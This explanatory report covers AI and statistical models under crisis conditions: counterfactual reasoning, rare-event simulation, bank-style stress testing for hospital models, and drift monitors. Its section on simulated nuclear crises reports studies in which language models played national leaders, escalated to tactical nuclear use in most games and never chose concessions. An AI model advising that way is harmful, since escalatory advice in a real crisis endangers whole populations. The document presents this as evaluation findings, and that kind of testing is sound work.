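*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) found that models often relied on stored knowledge even when the prompt supplied a new premise. Those models are now old, but the weakness has not disappeared. *The Illusion of What If* (August 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on tracing the consequences of open-ended "what if" premises. All six were far from perfect, though they did better on science and technology, where stable mechanisms govern the consequences, than on other subjects.

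Surprising human behaviour is particularly hard for models to predict. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) asked models to judge the effects of real policies. Reasoning step by step multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 17 in general, but by less than 5 when the true result was counter-intuitive. Models were right only 39% of the time about a famous experiment in which fining parents for collecting their children late made lateness more common. Models were no more accurate on better-known studies, which suggests that they were not simply reciting results.

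A language model may be more useful for predicting how heat affects a power line than for predicting how people will respond to a stay-at-home order when they are frightened.

### What language models chose in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from a list of actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list.

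The setup strongly affected these choices. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in about one in six games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may have contributed to the difference. To simulate accidents, the game sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, and this caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars.

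In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios, asking for one decision at a time. They varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers. The models chose either to use nuclear weapons or to threaten to use them in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model.

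Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so the same model can look restrained or reckless depending on the test. A single question involves no opponent, history of bluffs or approaching defeat. A ministry that tested a model only with such questions could be badly surprised by its advice later in a real crisis.

Even within one format, all five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear policies. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear choices by up to 8 percentage points.

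Neither study had people make the same decisions. Both cite older work by Lamparth and colleagues, who found that language models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. All the models in these studies now have successors, which need their own tests.

### Using each for what it does best

The French lockdown suggests a division of labour. A narrow model, or a physics-based one for the weather, produces the numbers. A general model reads the news and judges whether the narrow model's assumptions still hold. A hospital could set this up as follows:

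1. Write down what the admissions model assumes, for example that staff admit the same kinds of patient as before and that planned surgery is going ahead.
2. Each morning, have a language model read official notices and internal memos, then list any assumption that has failed, the date it failed and the passage that says so.
3. Have a member of staff check the passage.
4. Apply a correction agreed in advance, such as giving recent days much more weight.

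The language model then affects the forecast only by choosing among agreed corrections, so it cannot insert a number that is seven million times too high. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025) suggests a similar use for demand models built from separate parts. At the start of a lockdown, an operator could change only the weekly pattern and leave the temperature effect alone.

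Correcting a model after a false alarm can make its forecasts worse, because a model that gives recent days too much weight reacts to random variation. If a justified correction reduces the error by *b* and a needless one increases it by *c*, the correction is worth making when the probability of a real change is above *c*/(*b* + *c*). In France, telling the filter about the lockdown reduced the error by about 0.9 percentage points. If a needless reset increased it by 0.3 points (an invented figure), resetting the filter would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a real change was above 25%.

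None of these studies tested the whole arrangement on a real crisis. A hospital can collect evidence now by saving the language model's daily judgments before anyone knows the outcome, so that the outcome can't be in the model's training data. It should also run the same process without the language model, to see whether reading the news improves the results.

The arrangement would miss changes that nobody has written about, such as the early shift in the Southampton admissions model's inputs.

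## Making training and test data for crises that have not happened

A hospital with no records from a 40°C day can still make artificial data for one. The simplest method is to repeat the closest records it has, so that 50 visits from a 36°C day count as 5,000. Like reweighting, this makes the model depend heavily on a few patients and adds no new kinds of case, such as heatstroke if none of the 50 patients had it.

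A simulator can produce cases that nobody has recorded, if its rules still hold under harsher conditions. In *Reservoir*, Dudley, Magdaleno and Eisenberg (2026) describe one that has produced 500,000 artificial disease outbreaks. For each outbreak, it randomly draws the properties of the disease, the population and the government's response, then simulates the spread day by day. It then adds underreporting and delays to the true case counts, so that a model trains on the kind of flawed figures a health agency would receive.

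### Steering a simulation and correcting for it

Most runs of a random simulation produce ordinary outcomes. Suppose the hottest day of a city's summer follows a bell curve with a mean of 34°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. About one summer in 100,000 would then reach 42.5°C, so it would take about a million simulated summers to produce ten that do.

*Importance sampling* tilts the simulator towards the rare event and then corrects for the tilt. Raising the mean by 3.9°C makes a 42.5°C summer about a one-in-100 event, so 1,000 runs produce about ten. Each run then gets a weight:

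weight = probability of that outcome in the original simulator / its probability in the tilted one

A run that peaks at 42.5°C has a weight of about 0.0017, and one that peaks at 44°C about 0.0004, because the tilt favours hotter summers more strongly. Runs above the threshold have an average weight of about 0.001, so the weights of ten such runs add up to about 0.01. Dividing that sum by the 1,000 runs gives the true rate of one in 100,000.

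A badly chosen tilt can miss some causes of a crisis. If the tilt produces heat only by drying out the soil, heatwaves with other causes will rarely appear. The few of these that do appear will have enormous weights, and the estimated rate of heatwaves will usually be too low.

*Splitting* does not require designing a tilt. A one-in-100,000 event might consist of five stages, each with a one-in-ten chance. At the end of each stage, the simulator keeps the 10% of runs closest to the event and makes ten copies of each. Each copy counts a tenth as much as the original. With 100 runs per stage, this takes 500 short runs instead of a million full ones.

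The difficulty is telling which runs are promising, because today's temperature says little about a heatwave two weeks away. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, used an AI weather model to judge this:

1. Start 400 runs of a simplified physics-based climate model on 2 July, each from slightly different conditions.
2. Once the runs have drifted apart, pause them every five days and have the AI model make 100 quick forecasts of early August from each one.
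3. Copy the runs with the hottest forecasts, stop the coolest and slightly disturb the copies so that they diverge.
4. Weight the results to undo the selection.

For week-long heatwaves in France and the US Midwest, the 400 steered runs matched the frequencies in 50,000 ordinary runs, even for events expected once in 50,000 years. Estimates from 400 ordinary runs were accurate only for events expected up to about once in 50 years. Steering by current temperature produced no heatwaves hotter than those expected about once in 100 years. The AI-guided method produced examples of the rarest heatwaves with about a hundredth of the usual computation, although it improved precision for France by at most about 25-fold.

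The AI model could not have done this alone, because its own 50,000 simulations gave the wrong frequency for even once-a-decade heat. The combined method used it only to select which physics runs to copy, and the weights corrected for those selections, so its errors made the method less efficient but not less accurate. The results are still only as realistic as the climate model, which Lancelin and colleagues did not test against the real climate.

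### 7,424 forecasts of the same summer

AI forecasts take so little computation that researchers can also find extremes by running thousands of them. For every day of summer 2023, Risser, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023*, made 7,424 forecasts with 29 versions of a neural network, each from slightly altered starting conditions. They then compared the temperatures forecast ten days ahead with those observed. The 7,424-member ensemble missed 0.6% of the observed heat extremes, while the European Centre's 50-member physics ensemble missed 5.8%.

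A larger ensemble will always miss less, so each ensemble's miss rate needs to be compared with the rate expected by chance. If the real summer were statistically another member, it would be hotter than all 50 members of the smaller ensemble about 2% of the time and hotter than all 7,424 members of the larger one about 0.01% of the time. Both ensembles missed more often than that, so even the larger one did not reach the worst plausible heat everywhere.

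The usual alternative is *extreme value theory*, which fits a curve to the highest values in a small sample and extends it to estimate rarer ones. The researchers used it to estimate, from the physics ensemble, a temperature that only one simulated summer in 1,000 would exceed. On 30.6% of the world's land, the huge ensemble's estimate was higher than the curve's, typically by 1°C to 3°C. Some of the difference arises because the two weather models have different average temperatures. When the researchers fitted the curve to 58 of the AI model's own forecasts, its estimates were only about 0.25°C too cool on average, but 4°C too cool in some places.

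### Searching for disasters and generating them

A tester who wants to know how a system could fail, and not how often, can search for failures directly. *Gray Swan Factory* (2026) describes a search that starts from an observed cyclone and looks for an extreme version of it while staying close to the observed weather. A tester can aim the same kind of search at an AI system. Starting from a real case *x*, the search looks for the change δ that maximises

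error(*x* + δ) − λ × implausibility(δ)

A larger λ keeps the scenario closer to the real case. If λ is too small, the search may find failures only in absurd scenarios, such as a hospital with 900 patients aged 110. The search gives no probabilities, so a tester cannot use the number of failures found as a failure rate.

Generative AI can also work backwards from a disaster. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) reports a model that produces a thousand 66-hour weather sequences, all ending in the same event, such as Superstorm Sandy. Some of the sequences may not be physically realistic.

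Hiding the worst real cases from a generator makes it easier to test whether it can go beyond its training data. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) did this in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* with StormGen, a model that continues a storm from its first hours of rain. They removed 96 of the most extreme storm records in southeast Texas, including Hurricane Harvey, from the training data and generated 32 continuations of each. For a typical hidden storm, about a third of the continuations were within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak rainfall.

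This looks better than the result for FourCastNet, which could not forecast strong cyclones after training without them. But the team set StormGen to produce an extreme storm, whereas a forecasting model has to predict whether one will occur. StormGen also overestimated the rainfall. Given one hour of Harvey's rain, it produced a median forecast of 268 mm over the next 24 hours for two Houston watersheds, compared with 168 mm in the reference data. Such storms are useful for testing flood plans, but Tsao and colleagues say the storms need calibration before being used to estimate how often floods will occur.

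Learned driving simulators generate what a car's cameras and laser sensors would detect as it moves through an artificial scene. Waymo announced one in February 2026, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. A simulated street with dark traffic lights could show whether a car crosses safely, but it would not show the queue for remote helpers unless the simulation included them. Similarly, prices in generated market data do not react to a model's sales unless the simulation includes traders who respond to those sales.

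### Training on simulated crises and testing on real ones

The most convincing evidence for synthetic data comes from models trained on simulated crises and then tested on a real one. *Instantaneous tracking of earthquake growth with elastogravity signals* (Licciardi, Bletery and colleagues, 2022) uses a neural network to estimate an earthquake's size from tiny changes in gravity, which travel at the speed of light and arrive before the shaking. Few real recordings of these signals exist, so the team simulated 500,000 earthquakes off Japan and added real background noise. They drew magnitudes evenly from 5.5 to 10, which made giant earthquakes as common as moderate ones.

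The team then replayed recordings of the magnitude 9.0 earthquake that struck Japan in 2011 through the network. From 55 seconds after the start, the network's estimate stayed within 0.3 of the earthquake's true magnitude at that moment. Japan's warning system had put the final magnitude at about 8.1, equivalent to about a twentieth of the energy the earthquake released. When the researchers replaced the gravity signal with noise, the estimate stayed near 6.5, so the high estimate came from the signal and not from a bias toward giant earthquakes. The network works reliably only above about magnitude 8.3, and this test covered a single earthquake. Bletery, Hourcade and colleagues (2026) report in *The potential of prompt elasto-gravity signals and graph neural networks* that they are testing ways to build a successor into the tsunami warning systems of Peru and Alaska.

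Oishi, Furumura and Imamura (2026), in *Real-time probabilistic tsunami forecasting via generative AI*, trained a model on 1,613 simulated tsunamis and gave it measurements from five offshore stations during the 2011 tsunami. With the first 25 minutes of data, which left about 35 minutes before the wave reached Sendai, the model estimated the chance of at least 2 metres of flooding at four local schools. It gave 98%, 86% and 59% for the three schools that suffered severe damage and 14% for the one that escaped severe flooding. The model ranked the schools correctly, but four are too few to show whether its probabilities are well calibrated.

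For epidemics, the best example is Mantis, a forecasting model trained only on simulated outbreaks. In *Mantis*, Dudley, Magdaleno and colleagues (2025) tested it on state-level COVID-19 deaths early in the pandemic, using the data available at the time. Its average error was 65% of the error from repeating the last known figure, compared with 66% for the official US ensemble, which combined dozens of expert forecasts. On a score that also covers the stated uncertainty, Mantis was slightly worse, at 63% compared with 61%. The same network trained only on real COVID-19 data, and updated as the pandemic went on, had an error more than three and a half times as large.

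Success on simulated crises does not guarantee success on real ones. *Deep Learning for Disease Outbreak Prediction* (2025) reports networks that scored almost perfectly on simulated outbreaks. The team's own model beat the others on real influenza data but did worse on COVID-19 data, possibly because the real series were short.

### Would the simulator have contained the crisis?

These tests all took place after the crises had happened, and the developers' knowledge of them shaped some of the simulators. Oishi and colleagues took their fault map and maximum rupture time from a reconstruction of the 2011 earthquake. *Early forecasting of tsunami inundation from tsunami and geodetic observation data* describes an older network whose 12,000 training scenarios also used that earthquake's fault geometry. The range of the simulator behind Mantis extends to "COVID-like pandemic dynamics".

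A simulator built in 2010 might have left out the 2011 Tohoku tsunami. Koketsu (2016), in *Scientific aspects of the Tohoku earthquake and Fukushima nuclear accident*, found that every earlier assessment of the region had failed to predict the earthquake and its tsunami. Synolakis and Kânoğlu, in *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, write that planners had "grossly underestimated" the earthquake they should design for. A training set based on the planners' figures would have contained the same error.

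Developers can partly avoid this by simulating well beyond what experts expect. The gravity network's training data went up to magnitude 10, larger than any earthquake on record, so it did not depend on anyone having predicted a magnitude 9 off Japan. Sometimes extreme scenarios are available but ignored. Koketsu notes that a 2008 assessment for a zone next to the Fukushima reactors had shown tsunamis higher than the plant. A wide range helps only with quantities the simulator includes, though. If a developer leaves out remote helpers, for example, simulating more extreme weather will not show when they would be overwhelmed.

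### When nobody knows the new relationship

The simulated earthquakes and tsunamis came with correct answers because the same physics applies to large events and small ones. A simulated 40°C day gives an admissions model its inputs, but not the number of patients who would come or the rules staff would use to admit them. If the developer takes those from ordinary days, the model will learn from the synthetic data that a heatwave changes neither.

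When a simulation depends on a relationship that nobody knows, testers can try several possibilities. A hospital could suppose that extreme heat raises admissions by 5%, 20% or 50%, and check whether the model's forecast would lead it to call in enough staff each time. If it would have enough staff in all three cases, not knowing the true figure does little harm. If it would fall short at 50%, the hospital knows to track the rise in admissions in the first hours of a heatwave. Training a model on a range of relationships can help in the same way, but the model will still absorb any assumption they all share. The Mantis paper acknowledges that a simulator that overstates the effect of interventions would produce a model with the same bias.

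### What oversampling does to probabilities

A model trained on data full of crises tends to predict them too often. Suppose one emergency patient in 1,000 has heatstroke, and a developer repeats those records until they make up half the training data. The model's probabilities then describe a world in which half of all patients have heatstroke. The correction uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

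corrected odds = model's odds × (real odds of heatstroke / odds in the training data)

If the model gives a patient a 90% chance of heatstroke, the odds are 9. The real odds of heatstroke among patients are 1/999 and the odds in the training data are 1, so the corrected odds are about 0.009, a chance of 0.9%. If a heatwave raises the real rate to one patient in 50, the same 90% is corrected to about 16%. The correction depends on the current rate, which is hard to know early in a crisis. It also assumes that the repeated patients resemble new ones.

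The tsunami model has a version of this problem. Its developers balanced the training data by magnitude, so in the first minutes after an earthquake, when measurements are scarce, its probabilities partly reflect that balance rather than how often great earthquakes occur. Reservoir's frequencies are also distorted, because the simulator discards outbreaks that die out almost at once unless users change the default setting. A model trained on the remaining outbreaks could overestimate the chance that a handful of cases will become an epidemic.

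### Checking a synthetic dataset

A buyer whose supplier relies on synthetic data can ask for the following:

1. **The source of the extremes.** Equations that hold in a crisis are a better basis than patterns learned from ordinary days. If a learned model produced the extremes, ask whether a physical model or an expert has checked them.
2. **A test on a hidden crisis.** The developers should have removed a real extreme from the training data and chosen the simulator's settings without using it.
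3. **Realistic uncertainty.** Risser and colleagues required that the spread of their forecasts match the size of the errors. Too little spread leaves out plausible disasters, and too much fills the data with implausible ones.
4. **The true frequencies.** The dataset should include weights or real-world rates, and a count of any runs the developers discarded.
5. **The fixed assumptions.** Ask which relationships stay the same in every scenario, and whether people, data feeds and other companies' systems can fail or respond.
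6. **A comparison without the synthetic data.** Train the same model with and without it, then score both versions on real ordinary days and on the most extreme real days available. The synthetic data should improve the second score without spoiling calibration on the first.

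## Stress testing and model risk management borrowed from finance

Data on a simulated crisis are of little use until someone decides what score a model must reach and who must act if it falls short. Banks have long had official guidance on this. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, a guide to managing *model risk*, the harm from a wrong model or from misusing a sound one. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, issued the UK counterpart, SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024.

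### What a bank does with a model

The details differ between the two countries, but the procedure is roughly this:

1. List every model, with its purpose, its known weaknesses and the people responsible for it.
2. Rank the models by how much depends on them and how complex they are, and check the top ones hardest.
3. Have people who did not build a model look for its faults. The Federal Reserve called this "effective challenge" in SR 11-7 and said it takes incentives, competence and influence, so a critic whom managers can ignore does not count.
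4. Keep comparing the model's outputs with what happened.
5. Set a limit on how far results may stray. In its consultation draft, the PRA (2022) suggested that crossing the limit should lead to closer monitoring, the use of an alternative model, or rebuilding.
6. Decide in advance what to do when the model underperforms.

The UK list also includes each model's "operating boundaries". The PRA (2023) defines these as the range of data used to fit the model, including how the variables moved together, and tells banks to assume more risk when a shock takes a model outside them. These boundaries are close to a training distribution, and conditions like PJM's in 2022, when only the combination was unusual, would fall outside them.

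Step 6 is often an *overlay*, a change that experts make to a model's output because they know something the model leaves out. PJM's staff did this when they raised a demand forecast by hand. In *PS6/23* (2023), the PRA, which regulates banks, accepts that they need overlays but wants strong controls on them. A hospital could copy this by recording who changed a forecast, why, and when the change expires, then checking whether the adjusted forecast was better than the original.

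### The rules in December 2026

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with new joint guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps most of the old procedure, but it is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing. It therefore covers a boosted-tree model that scores loan applicants but not a language model that reads their letters. The agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

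The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. (Following a presidential order, the agency now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI.) The framework ranks systems by what would happen if they failed, so a simple rule-based agent that can move money may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents (OCC, 2026). A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists two considerations, neither of them a requirement, that bear directly on crises: monitoring rare harmful events as well as average performance, and testing how a bank would suspend a system and carry on without it.

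In the UK, by contrast, the PRA's *SS1/23* (2023) applies to models of any technology. It covers AI because its definition of a model includes methods whose output is not a number. It applies only to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. Since 16 April 2026, the PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026) has required those banks to judge their stress-test models by the same principles. However, following SS1/23 is not a condition for permission to use a model, according to the PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026).

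### Counting breaches

Banks that trade in markets calculate a daily loss limit called *value at risk*. With a 99% limit, losses should exceed it on 1% of days, or 2.5 times in 250 trading days, which is about a year. Since 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, has sorted models into three zones by how often losses breach the limit. Assuming that breaches are independent, the chances of landing in each zone are:

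| Breaches in 250 days | Zone | Capital required under the 1996 rules, as a multiple of the limit | Chance if the true breach rate is 1% | Chance if it is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3 | 89% | 44% |
| 5–9 | Yellow | 3.4–3.85 | 11% | 53% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 | 0.03% | 3% |

A red result is strong evidence that a model is flawed, but a green result is only weak evidence for the model, because one whose limit fails at twice the stated rate still has a 44% chance of staying green.

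The count also leaves out timing. Suppose two banks each have four breaches in a year, which puts both in the green zone. The first bank's breaches are months apart, and the second's all fall within ten days in March. If breaches came independently at the promised rate, the chance of four within any ten-day period that year would be less than 1 in 2,000. The second bank's limit is probably too low in a panic and may be too high the rest of the time. Federal Reserve economists James O'Brien and Paweł Szerszeń found this pattern at large US banks, whose limits were very cautious before the 2008 crisis but were breached too often, and in clusters, during it. Statistical models that responded quickly to recent market swings did not produce such clusters.

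A hospital could run the same test on its bed forecasts. Each day the model would give a number of beds that demand should exceed only 1% of the time, and the hospital would count the breaches. It could add a second alarm for three breaches within ten days. If the model were accurate and its errors independent, this alarm would go off in fewer than 3% of years.

Counting breaches also ignores their size, so a loss £1 above the limit counts the same as a loss ten times the limit. Partly for this reason, the Basel Committee's newer rules base capital requirements on the average of the worst 2.5% of losses, a form of conditional value at risk, though they keep the count of breaches as a check.

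### Stress tests and reverse stress tests

A backtest can only use days that have happened. In a supervisory stress test, the regulator writes a severe scenario, and models estimate what it would do to each bank. The Federal Reserve's 2025 scenario had unemployment rising to 10% and house prices falling by a third. Suppose a bank has £10 billion of capital against £100 billion of risk-weighted assets, and the scenario costs it £4 billion. Its capital ratio falls from 10% to 6%, so it passes if the minimum is 4.5%.

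A *reverse stress test* starts from failure and looks for possible causes. This bank would fall below the minimum if it lost more than £5.5 billion, so its staff ask what could cause such a loss and whether any of the causes is plausible. They don't have to guess at the start which kind of crisis to prepare for. UK banks do this as part of their regular assessment of how much capital they need. JD Supra's *UK PRA Policy Statement On Final Simplified Capital Regime For SDDTs* reports that rules on how often they update it changed in January 2026.

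### How well the tests have worked

Before 2008, most banks wrote their own stress-test scenarios and made them too mild. The Basel Committee later found that these scenarios typically produced losses of no more than a quarter's earnings. The American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were subject to a supervisory stress test, but their regulator still rated them adequately capitalised in the months before the government took them over. The economists Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen found that the regulator had never re-estimated the test's model of mortgage defaults while the test was in force.

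Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had grown so quickly that its first supervisory stress test was not due until 2024. An earlier test might not have helped, because the Federal Reserve's main scenarios at the time were recessions in which interest rates fell, whereas the bank lost money when rising rates cut the value of its bonds. Depositors then withdrew more than $40 billion in a day, about a quarter of its deposits. A reverse test that began with a run on deposits would have been more likely to reveal the weakness.

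The bank's own model also showed that it had breached its limits on interest-rate risk. Managers responded by changing the model's assumptions about how long depositors would stay. According to the Federal Reserve's review, this lowered the measured risk but not the actual risk. A risk limit gives little protection if the people who breach it can also change how the risk is calculated.

In March 2020, trading losses at many large banks breached the daily limits several times within weeks. The usual rules would have required those banks to hold more capital in the middle of a panic. Several regulators, including the PRA, softened this penalty because they blamed extreme markets rather than faulty models. That probably helped banks keep trading, but it also suspended the usual consequences of model failure just when the models were failing.

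Models of loan losses had a different problem, because the usual relationship between unemployment and defaults changed. Unemployment jumped beyond anything in the models' recent data, but payment holidays and government support kept many borrowers from defaulting. Banks relied heavily on overlays, which are expert adjustments to a model's output, but the experts did not know how much the relationship had changed. Many banks later released money they had set aside for losses that did not come.

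The best-known successful stress test is the American one of 2009. Regulators examined the 19 largest bank groups, published estimated losses of about $600 billion and told ten of the groups to raise a combined $75 billion. Many economists credit the results with restoring confidence, though the government also helped by promising to supply any capital that investors would not. Europe's 2010 test had no comparable backing and passed Ireland's two largest banks, which needed a rescue within months.

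The large banks came through the pandemic well capitalised, though governments were supporting their borrowers. Stress tests seem to have been most useful when they forced banks to hold more capital. They have been much less reliable at predicting which bank would fail or why, so passing should carry little weight unless the bank also has a margin for scenarios the tests did not include.

### A stress test for a hospital model

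Suppose a hospital uses its admissions model in triage, to flag patients who will probably need a bed and to forecast how many beds to prepare. On ordinary days, the model misses 10% of the patients who need one. The hospital could set these tests, with invented pass marks:

| Scenario | What changes | Pass mark | Owner, and what happens after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four days at 40°C | Visits rise to 350 a day, and the share of patients needing a bed rises by 5%, 20% or 50% in separate runs | The bed forecast is never more than 10% too low | Head of operations plans staffing from a simple heat rule instead |
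| A new infection | Patients with fever and mild symptoms now need a bed | The model misses no more than 15% of patients who need one | Medical director stops its use for patients with fever |
| Patient-records link fails on a busy night | Every patient's date of last admission is blank for 12 hours | No patient gets a score that treats the blank as a long absence | Head of IT makes the model stop when the link fails |

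The hospital should also run the first and last scenarios together, since heat caused the computer failure at Guy's and St Thomas'. It should have triage staff assess the same cases without the model. If they miss 25% of the patients with the new infection who need a bed, a model that misses 18% has failed its pass mark but is still better than staff working alone, so suspending it would do harm. It would be better to keep the model and add a second check on patients with fever.

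Someone other than the owner should approve the pass marks before the test and any later changes to them, to prevent a repeat of what happened at Silicon Valley Bank. Naming an owner also matters. Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board have suggested that overall accountability is more important than having a person check AI decisions. For example, a medical director can withdraw the model, while a nurse who approves hundreds of discharges has little power to fix it.

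For the reverse test, the hospital might define failure as sending home ten patients in one day who needed a bed. A senior nurse rereads the discharge list, so

patients wrongly sent home = visits × share needing a bed × model's miss rate × share of misses the nurse does not catch

On an ordinary day with 300 visits, 30% of patients need a bed. The model misses 10% of them and a nurse catches 90% of those misses, so about one patient who needs a bed is sent home (300 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1). In a heatwave with 350 visits, 40% of patients need a bed and the model's miss rate doubles to 20%, so it misses 28 patients. Ten of them are sent home if the nurse catches only 64% of the misses. She catches 90% of the misses on the part of the list she reads, so this happens when she has time to read only about 71% of it.

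If the model's miss rate stayed at 10%, the nurse would have to skip about two-thirds of the list before ten patients were wrongly sent home. The failure therefore requires either a very overstretched nurse, or a moderately overstretched nurse and a worse model. A heatwave could easily cause the second combination. Calling in another nurse to keep the catch rate at 90% would cut the number wrongly sent home to about three, even without a better model.

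### Who has begun to do this for AI

Financial regulators have gone furthest. Besides the Bank of England's simulations of AI herding, supervisors there and at the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because of advances in AI, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). American regulators are asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. The group representing US state regulators, which supervise about 79% of the country's banks, has published questions and risk tiers for examining AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

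In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs AI Live Testing, which helps firms try out AI in real markets. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws on it for examples of good and poor practice. In the US, federal agencies left AI agents out of their guidance, but state attorneys general have asked Congress for firmer action, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026).

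The closest match outside finance is the European Union's AI Act. It classes systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk and requires their developers to test them against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The Act does not prescribe crisis scenarios, so a developer could meet a threshold by testing only on ordinary patients.

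The US standards agency NIST published a voluntary framework in 2023 that includes keeping an inventory of AI systems and being able to switch them off. California's law on the most advanced models, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. Government institutes in the UK and the US test such models, but mainly for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks. A hospital could not learn from any of these measures whether its bed forecasts would stay accurate in a heatwave.

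### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

A bank can add up its results in money, so a £5 million gain on currencies offsets a £5 million loss on bonds. In a hospital, shorter waits for sprained ankles don't make up for a missed sepsis case, so the hospital needs separate limits for different harms. A model can then pass some limits and fail others, which leaves a harder decision for whoever is responsible for the result.

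A bank's capital absorbs losses from any cause, including those that no scenario covered, so even a poor stress test can make a bank safer if it leads the bank to hold more capital. A hospital's spare beds and staff are a narrower buffer. They help when a forecast is too low, but they don't help a patient who has already been sent home partly because of a model's error.

AI models can also change too quickly for a bank-style record to build up. If a supplier replaces a model every 60 days, a version that breaches its limit on 2% of days rather than the promised 1% has about a 30% chance of showing no breaches before it is replaced. In models that recalibrate themselves, many small changes can add up to a large one that nobody has tested, a risk the PRA asks banks to manage. A hospital can partly solve both problems by running every new version on the same past days and crisis scenarios before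 using it, and comparing the results with those of the original version as well as the last one.

Reusing the scenarios lets suppliers tune their models to pass them. The Federal Reserve's October 2025 proposal to publish its stress-test models and scenarios in advance for comment carries the same risk. Banks could plan better and challenge mistakes, but they could also arrange their holdings to do well on the test. A hospital can publish the kinds of emergency it tests but keep some of the specific cases secret, replacing them once a supplier has seen them.

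## Detecting unfamiliar conditions and handing over control

A stress test covers only the scenarios that someone thought of. Once a model is in use, someone has to notice when conditions fall outside those scenarios, and something else has to take over from the model. Warning signs can include unusual inputs, high stated uncertainty, disagreement among several models, or outside news such as a declared emergency.

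### Monitoring the inputs

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, built a monitor for a model that predicts deaths among hospital inpatients. They used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. A monitor of this kind works as follows:

1. Keep a reference sample of records from the period the model learned from.
2. Run the model on the reference sample and on the last 14 days of records, and keep only its outputs, which are easier to compare than dozens of inputs.
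3. Measure how much the two sets of outputs differ.
4. Estimate how often chance would produce a difference that large, for example by shuffling the two sets together and splitting them at random 999 times.
5. Raise an alarm if the answer is less than 5%, and repeat the next day.

The Toronto monitor detected a shift in April 2020, during the first wave and lockdown. It detected none when the researchers compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years, so monitoring over a long window can miss a short crisis.

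A monitor that checks only a short window of recent data has too few records to detect some changes. Kore, Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested drift monitors on 239,235 chest X-rays in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*. The monitor detected the arrival of COVID-19, though late, while the diagnostic model's ranking score barely changed. In a separate test, the team artificially raised the share of male patients. The monitor never detected this change with 500 images, and with 4,000 it needed a 40% increase. An emergency department with 300 visits a day would take about 13 days to collect 4,000 records, although a crisis that changes the inputs drastically should be detectable sooner.

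An alarm also does not prove that the model is doing worse. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, altered the internal features of two X-ray models in six ways that left every output unchanged. A monitor of the features raised an alarm all six times, and a monitor of the outputs never did. When the team degraded the images, with changes such as blur or noise, the feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. The change in the model's average predicted probability, which a hospital could plot every day, best predicted how much the Brier score would worsen. Both models fell short of the accuracy the team had required in advance, so these results are evidence about the monitors and not about clinical safety.

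### Relationship shifts stay hidden until outcomes arrive

In a pure relationship shift, the distribution of inputs stays the same but their relationship to outcomes changes. No input monitor can detect this, because anything calculated from the inputs alone stays the same, as *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) points out.

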